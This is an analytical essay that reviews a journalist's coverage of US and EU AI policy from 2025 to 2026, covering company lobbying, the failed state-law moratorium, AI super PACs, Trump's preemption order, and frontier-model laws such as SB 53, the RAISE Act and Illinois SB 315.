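In early 2025, Krietzberg noticed the change in mood that led to the new dates, though he could hardly have known the dates themselves. On February 13, in *Paris AI Summit*, he mentioned that the EU had withdrawn a proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. The article was mainly about an international summit where European leaders talked mostly about investment and Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Krietzberg saw little will for international oversight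 and put his hopes in individual countries and states.

### What the AI companies wanted

The White House invited suggestions for its Action Plan, and several AI companies responded in March. Krietzberg covered the first response on March 7 in *Anthropic offers policy suggestions to US government*. He thought the staff cuts reportedly coming at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would cripple the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic wanted the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute and develop national security tests for AI models. It also asked for tighter export controls on chips, better security at AI labs, faster adoption of AI across the government, and at least 50 gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. Krietzberg noted that the country had used roughly 450 gigawatts in 2023.

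He wrote that Anthropic, like every AI company, was motivated "first and solely" by a desire to sell its product. The only two of its requests that stood out to him were AI assistants for government workers and more energy with fewer permits, both of which would help Anthropic sell more AI. He also thought its forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive during Trump's term was convenient, because it made supporting AI companies sound like a matter of national survival.

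He was right to be suspicious of those two requests. The administration was also receptive to them, since Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* described the plan's proposals on government adoption as closely aligned with its own recommendations. But "solely" is hard to defend because he set aside the requests that least fit his theory. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, led with export controls and government oversight of national security testing. Testing takes a developer time and money. In 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further and proposed giving the government authority to block dangerous deployments.

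A cynic could find a commercial motive for almost any request a company makes, including this one. As with Fei-Fei Li's investors, finding a motive doesn't settle whether the request is a good idea.

Ten days later, Krietzberg wrote about OpenAI and Google in *How Big Tech is using the AI 'race'*. Both companies wanted more energy infrastructure and legal protection for training on copyrighted work. OpenAI also wanted any testing of its models with the government to be "purely voluntary", and complained about "overly burdensome state laws". It justified much of this by citing competition with China. Krietzberg concluded that AGI was "nothing more than a tool" for getting what the company wanted from legislators.

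This was an early sign that his January guess about lobbying was half right. OpenAI did want Washington's help with the patchwork, but it was not asking for light federal rules in return. Anthropic, meanwhile, wanted the government to do more testing, while OpenAI wanted testing to stay optional. A theory that gives every AI company the same motive tends to hide that difference.

### "The misguided race to regulation"

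In late February, Krietzberg had covered a more basic objection to AI laws in *The misguided race to regulation*, about a paper by Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech. Mueller thinks "artificial intelligence" is the wrong target for regulation because it is not a single thing, a case he had already made in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024).

Mueller's argument starts with the label "AI", which people use for spam filters, face recognition, chatbots and much else. These applications differ from one another, and Mueller thinks no clear line separates them from ordinary computing. They are all built from computing devices, networks, data and software. Scientists already knew in the 1940s that computers might one day do such things, and progress since then has come from improvements in all four. Krietzberg's summary emphasizes better chips and more data.

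Mueller concludes that the problems are not new either. Social media and search companies have long used algorithms that keep people engaged even when that harms them, and the policy questions go back to the 1990s. A government that seriously wanted to govern "AI" would also have to govern chips, cloud computing, the internet, data and software. Mueller warns that this would threaten free expression and competition, and that some proposals would require a dangerous concentration of power. The alternative is to deal with the specific problems that particular applications cause.

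Krietzberg largely agreed. He called the idea of AI oversight "fundamentally flawed", partly because the term was so vague, and wrote that it was impossible to regulate everything under it. He thought some state laws were "really promising", such as those that protect artists from AI impersonation and those that protect victims of sexual harassment, who include people targeted with sexual deepfakes. Congress soon passed a law of this type, the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Trump signed it in May 2025.

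These are good examples because the victim and the harm are clear, and nobody has to decide what counts as intelligence. But a law can be precise even when the everyday word is vague. The EU AI Act mostly sorts systems by use, which is close to what Mueller recommends. Krietzberg reported Mueller's view that the EU would need control over networks and data to make the Act work. That may be true of some parts, but to stop an employer from using software to read workers' emotions, a regulator mainly needs the power to fine the employer. The EU also already has extensive data protection law.

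A more serious difficulty is that some dangers come from a model's general abilities. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argued in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that advanced models are broader and more versatile than earlier technologies. Even if nobody designed it for crime, a model that is good enough at programming to find and fix holes in a company's network may also be able to break in through them.

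There is now good evidence of this. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in. It then tested whether AI models could find one without help. The institute turned off the models' safeguards against hacking (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

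According to the AI Security Institute, no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, so Krietzberg could not have pointed to a model with that ability in February. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded at 73% of the tasks.

Hacking was already illegal, so a law about uses would add little here. It would punish attackers who were caught, but leave the developer free to decide whether to test the model and how well to protect it. The institute's results show how much depends on the safeguards, which is a reason for the law to require developers to have them. The results don't show what ordinary users can do with the public version.

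Mueller's side can reply that dangerous models will spread whatever one country does, so governments should concentrate on making networks harder to attack, which is ordinary security policy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre did respond to the results by telling organizations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin noted. But better defenses take time, and a government can also test models before their release, which can give defenders some warning. It is much harder to defend Mueller's claim, reported by Krietzberg, that today's AI raises no truly new policy questions.

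Krietzberg excepted existential risk from that claim, saying that scientists disagree about it and that no rigorous evidence supports it. It is unclear from his wording whether this was Mueller's judgment or his own. It may well have been both, since Krietzberg had told readers two weeks earlier that he was skeptical of existential risk.

Krietzberg's agreement with Mueller is hard to reconcile with his defense of SB 1047, which would have regulated the largest models regardless of how people used them. He had not answered Andrew Ng's objection to that approach in 2024, and six months later he endorsed much the same argument without mentioning the bill.

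Krietzberg may have changed his mind, since he had already been leaning toward targeted laws after the veto. He may also have thought of SB 1047 mainly as a law about harm. In his January special issue, he described it as a bill that would have held companies accountable if their products did catastrophic damage, which sounds much more like Mueller's approach. But that description leaves out the duties the bill would have imposed before any damage.

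The best way to reconcile the two positions is in Krietzberg's piece on the Paris summit. He wrote that companies openly trying to build AGI should not be allowed to do so without oversight, though he doubted they would succeed, and that governing the harms of current AI was "far more" important. On this view, a government could pass narrow laws on deepfakes and discrimination and also supervise the few companies building the most powerful models, without having to regulate "AI" as a whole. Krietzberg did not mention this when he wrote about Mueller, though it would have answered much of the paper.

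## The fight over state AI laws, June 2025 to December 2026

In January 2025, Krietzberg predicted that the states would set the standard for AI companies. But when he started at Puck that June, the House of Representatives had just passed a bill with a measure that would stop them from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. He wrote about the measure's defeat in July, in "The A.I. Moratorium War Is Just Beginning…".

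### How the moratorium was supposed to work

The state-law moratorium was a short provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill. It applied to cities and counties as well as states (Frazier and Thierer, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, 2025). A conservative critic writing for Fox News warned that it would override nearly all state and local rules on AI models and "automated decision systems", such as software that ranks job applicants. The moratorium put no federal rules in their place, and Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* called this kind of preemption unprecedented.

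The Senate's rules made the ban hard to pass. Republicans wanted to approve the bill by a simple majority, which the Byrd Rule allows only for provisions that mainly concern the budget. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Under the revised version, a state that enforced AI regulations would not receive federal broadband funding, the law firm Mintz (2025) reported.

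It was unclear how much money a state would lose. Cruz said the condition applied only to a new $500 million, but the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, reportedly wanted clearer wording so that the condition would not reach the whole $42.5 billion program, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Divided evenly, the $500 million comes to $10 million a state, which California might willingly have given up to keep its AI laws, while the whole program comes to $850 million a state.

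At the end of June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had criticized the moratorium, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt laws protecting children, artists and workers. The consumer group Public Citizen dismissed the exemptions as cosmetic in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025). Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

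Krietzberg found the size of the vote especially shocking. But the margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed. Krietzberg's headline was a better guide to what would happen next. Within days Brett Guthrie, a senior House Republican, said he would look for another way to override state laws. Cruz had already said the same. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* quoted a moratorium supporter at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, as saying "we're just getting started".

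### The arguments over preemption

Krietzberg quoted Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer first proposed the moratorium and called its defeat a "major turning point" in technology policy. More than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, and in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer expected the resulting patchwork of rules to discourage investment and make it harder to start a company. Under the moratorium, states could still have passed laws that applied to everyone regardless of technology. For example, a state could have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, just as it would if they had used a telephone.

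In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Thierer added that compliance costs hurt small companies most. He blamed Europe's weak digital economy on rules that treat entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent". Krietzberg had accepted part of this argument in 2024, when he wrote that a patchwork of state laws made compliance difficult and that federal rules made more sense.

The figure of 1,000 bills is less alarming than it sounds, because the Consumer Federation of America (2025) found that 846 of the 1,065 bills it counted had failed. It also found that more AI bills became law in Republican-leaning states than in Democratic ones, which makes it hard to blame the patchwork of state laws on a few liberal legislatures. A few dozen laws could still conflict with each other, but their number alone doesn't show that they do.

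The states' best reply was that Thierer had compared the patchwork with an alternative that didn't exist. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a response to Frazier and Thierer published by the New York State Senate, called this a "false choice" because the real alternative to state laws was almost no lasting federal law. This is a strong objection to the 2025 moratorium but not to preemption in general, because Congress could override state laws and pass national rules at the same time. A moratorium on its own would probably make national rules less likely, because companies would already have escaped the patchwork and would have little reason to ask Congress for anything more.

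Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) also argued that companies would still be able to lobby Washington under a moratorium, while voters' state representatives could no longer do anything for them.

Republican populists cared more about states' rights and their dislike of the technology industry. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she would not vote to destroy federalism and allow "the development of Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed the provision in the Senate. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, also opposed it. Thierer said in *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*, which the R Street Institute reprinted, that Republicans' "animus" toward Big Tech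 had made the difference.

### Adoption, a tax on AI companies, and nuclear power

Krietzberg's other policy pieces from 2025 mostly examined how closely governments had tied themselves to the AI industry. In late July he wrote about governments that were trying both to improve AI and to get people to use it. In a post about the piece, Krietzberg (2025) called this a distinctive feature of AI's development. One interviewee complained that American leadership in AI was not the same as larger profits for American companies.

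This distinction matters for regulation. A government that measures success by how many people use AI may see any restriction as a setback. But it might also conclude that people will use AI more if they can trust it, much as Krietzberg argued in 2024.

In September he interviewed Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, about a plan called "AI for America". Kelly wanted AI companies to pay into a federal fund for infrastructure and worker retraining. He also proposed AI education in schools and workplace guidelines negotiated with unions. Krietzberg noted in his opening, reprinted in Senator Mark Kelly's *In the News*, that polls showed strong support for regulation but Congress still hadn't set any real guidelines. He was skeptical of Kelly's reliance on the industry's "enormous profits", writing that few big technology companies other than chipmakers like Nvidia were making any profit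 from AI.

This was a good question about a plan that depended on profits, but Kelly had also suggested other sources, including a tax on revenue windfalls and charges for heavy use of power, water and land. Those charges wouldn't depend on profits, since a data center uses electricity whether or not its owner makes money. The more obvious problem was political. Axios, which the same page quotes, saw no clear way for the plan to pass soon.

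In November, Krietzberg covered nuclear power in "A.I. Goes Nuclear!" OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were counting on it to run their data centers, while the White House was loosening the rules for it. He wrote in a post that the administration's language often mirrored the companies' own. Similar language is weak evidence of influence, because both sides wanted more electricity and could have reached the same arguments separately. Still, the companies had asked the White House for energy infrastructure that March, and Anthropic had also asked for fewer permit requirements.

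Other work supports his concern about safety. In a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf warned that AI labs were investing in the nuclear companies that would supply them, which could create conflicts of interest. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the administration, wanting more energy for AI, had forced out career experts and was quickly rewriting thousands of pages of nuclear regulations. The AI industry can benefit from weaker regulation even in fields unrelated to AI models.

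### The super PACs

In August 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI laws. In *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million campaign*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote that it targets tougher laws and the politicians behind them. Krietzberg's portfolio lists "Big Tech's $100 Million Democracy Detox Plan", apparently a broadcast or podcast appearance about it. The title, which he may not have chosen, isn't quite right about the donors, because Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm and Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's.

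By April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main super PAC accounted for a little over $75 million of that and had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races by early summer, according to OpenSecrets figures published by the public radio station WYSU (2026). It still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $20 million to two affiliates. Its other donors include the AI company Perplexity and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

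On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety rules and has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That was about a seventh of what Leading the Future's network said it had raised.

The two sides fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that groups favoring AI safety spent $19 million to help Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8 million to oppose him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who told supporters that he would not take direction from either AI company.

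Anthropic was paying to help elect people who would regulate it, while its competitors' allies were paying to stop them. This is hard to fit into a story about one industry lobbying against regulation, which Krietzberg had come close to telling in March 2025 when he wrote that Anthropic, like every AI company, was driven solely by the wish to sell its product. The disagreement was real even if, as a cynic might say, Anthropic wants rules it already follows because they would cost its rivals more.

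The older picture of the money is still roughly right. The network opposing strict rules had announced far more than Anthropic gave, and much of its money came from venture capitalists. Daniel Colson had told Krietzberg after the SB 1047 veto that venture capitalists were behind much of the opposition to regulation, and Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from venture capital.

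### Trump's order against state laws

Congress failed again to pass a moratorium in November 2025, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. A draft had leaked three weeks earlier, as DLA Piper noted in *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Because a president cannot cancel a state law, the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and tied some federal grants to compliance. It also required the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrode state rules. Axios (2025) reported that populists in Trump's movement tried at the last minute to change the order and failed.

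In *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn predicted that the order would have little practical effect at first and advised companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws. This was mostly good advice. By June 2026, the statement that the order required from the Federal Trade Commission was more than two months late.

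Colorado was the exception. Its 2024 law dealt with discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a federal court blocked the law three days later, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. The state then repealed and replaced the law. But the legislature had already delayed the original law once before Trump's order, and the attorney general agreed to pause enforcement before the court acted, so the case doesn't show what would happen to a law that a state was determined to defend.

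### "Trump's Mythos Panic Attack"

By May 2026, the White House appeared to be changing direction. The New York Times had reported that Trump was considering government oversight of new models, and his economic adviser Kevin Hassett had suggested an approval process like the one for drugs. In the May 12 issue of *The Hidden Layer*, Krietzberg tried to find out why.

He gave two main causes. David Sacks, the adviser who had connected the White House to Silicon Valley, had left. Anthropic had also announced Claude Mythos, a model it decided not to release publicly, partly because it appeared able to find unknown security holes. Adam Kovacevich, who runs an industry trade group, said that banks had gone to the White House in alarm. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, also pointed to bank lobbyists. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, said that the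 shift had started months earlier and that much of the pressure had come from Vice President JD Vance's office.

Krietzberg thought genuine concern and political calculation were both plausible explanations, and he didn't claim to know which mattered more. His caution was justified, because his sources disagreed and none of them worked in the White House. The article is also less one-sided than his 2024 coverage of Gladstone, since it includes both the industry's representative and people who wanted more oversight. If the banks did change Trump's mind, business lobbying helped the case for regulation.

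He was less careful about the background. He wrote that Biden's order set up voluntary safety testing, but the order required the largest developers to report their test results. He also called Trump's first year "anything-goes," which overstates how much policy later changed. The July 2025 Action Plan, which he joked could have been written by the industry's lobbyists, had already backed government testing for national security risks. He reported that Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind had newly agreed to let the government test models before release. Those agreements were voluntary and fit the plan quite well.

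His tone had also changed. In March 2025 he had described AGI as a tool for getting favors from legislators. He still called Mythos only "ostensibly" too powerful to release, but he now wrote that the world was not ready for what AI could do to cybersecurity, a warning that didn't depend on believing in AGI.

Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, played down talk of an approval process in a post praising "innovators, not bureaucracy". Critics worried that Trump might use a licensing system for censorship. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* said a moratorium on state laws had become even less likely. Trump issued another AI order in June 2026, but by December no federal statute yet required developers to get approval before releasing a model.

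### The midterms and the January 2025 forecasts

In the May issue, Krietzberg reported that Missouri's Senate had passed a bill to deny AI systems legal personhood, so that a chatbot could never own property or marry. He took no position on whether such bills were wise, but saw them as part of a populist reaction in both parties. According to the subhead of another of his Puck pieces, "Will America's Next President Run Against A.I.?", AI wasn't yet a top issue for voters, but strategists were seeing early signs of a revolt against the technology industry.

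The midterms fit that description fairly well. AI mattered mainly as a subject of debate, as Alexander (2026) wrote in *The United States midterms come for AI*, and not because deepfakes flooded the campaign. Democrats won control of Congress, and Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker called for national rules on AI safety, privacy and data centers (CBS News, *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal regulations*, 2026).

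Almost two years after Krietzberg made them, his forecasts about Congress and the states had held up well. He had written that he would be "very surprised" if anything came of Congress's interest in AI rules. The Take It Down Act, which bans sexual deepfakes and requires online platforms to remove them, proved him wrong within five months if his forecast is taken literally. But the Act doesn't regulate how AI developers build, test or release their models, which was the main question. Congress had been discussing such rules with Altman and others since 2023 and had passed none by December 2026.

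Krietzberg had not foreseen that Congress would try to stop the states. He was lucky that it failed twice, because he had also predicted that the states would set the standard, with California in the lead. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The New Republic described New York's law, the RAISE Act, as a copy of SB 53. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

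These laws give some idea of how much the patchwork burdens companies that develop frontier models. A company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and a start-up is exempt from New York's law. Thierer's concern about small companies applies much better to laws like Colorado's, which can affect any business that uses AI to make important decisions.

Krietzberg had also predicted that the standard would not be "especially high". That was true of SB 53, which required less than SB 1047 would have, but it is becoming less true. In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits, which SB 1047 would also have required, start in 2028.

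Federal law may eventually go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

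None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) pointed out that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, and hoped this would push Congress toward a modest law. In January 2025, Krietzberg thought companies might ask for a similarly small amount of federal regulation. But all three current proposals would let states keep stronger rules, so none would end the patchwork of state laws.
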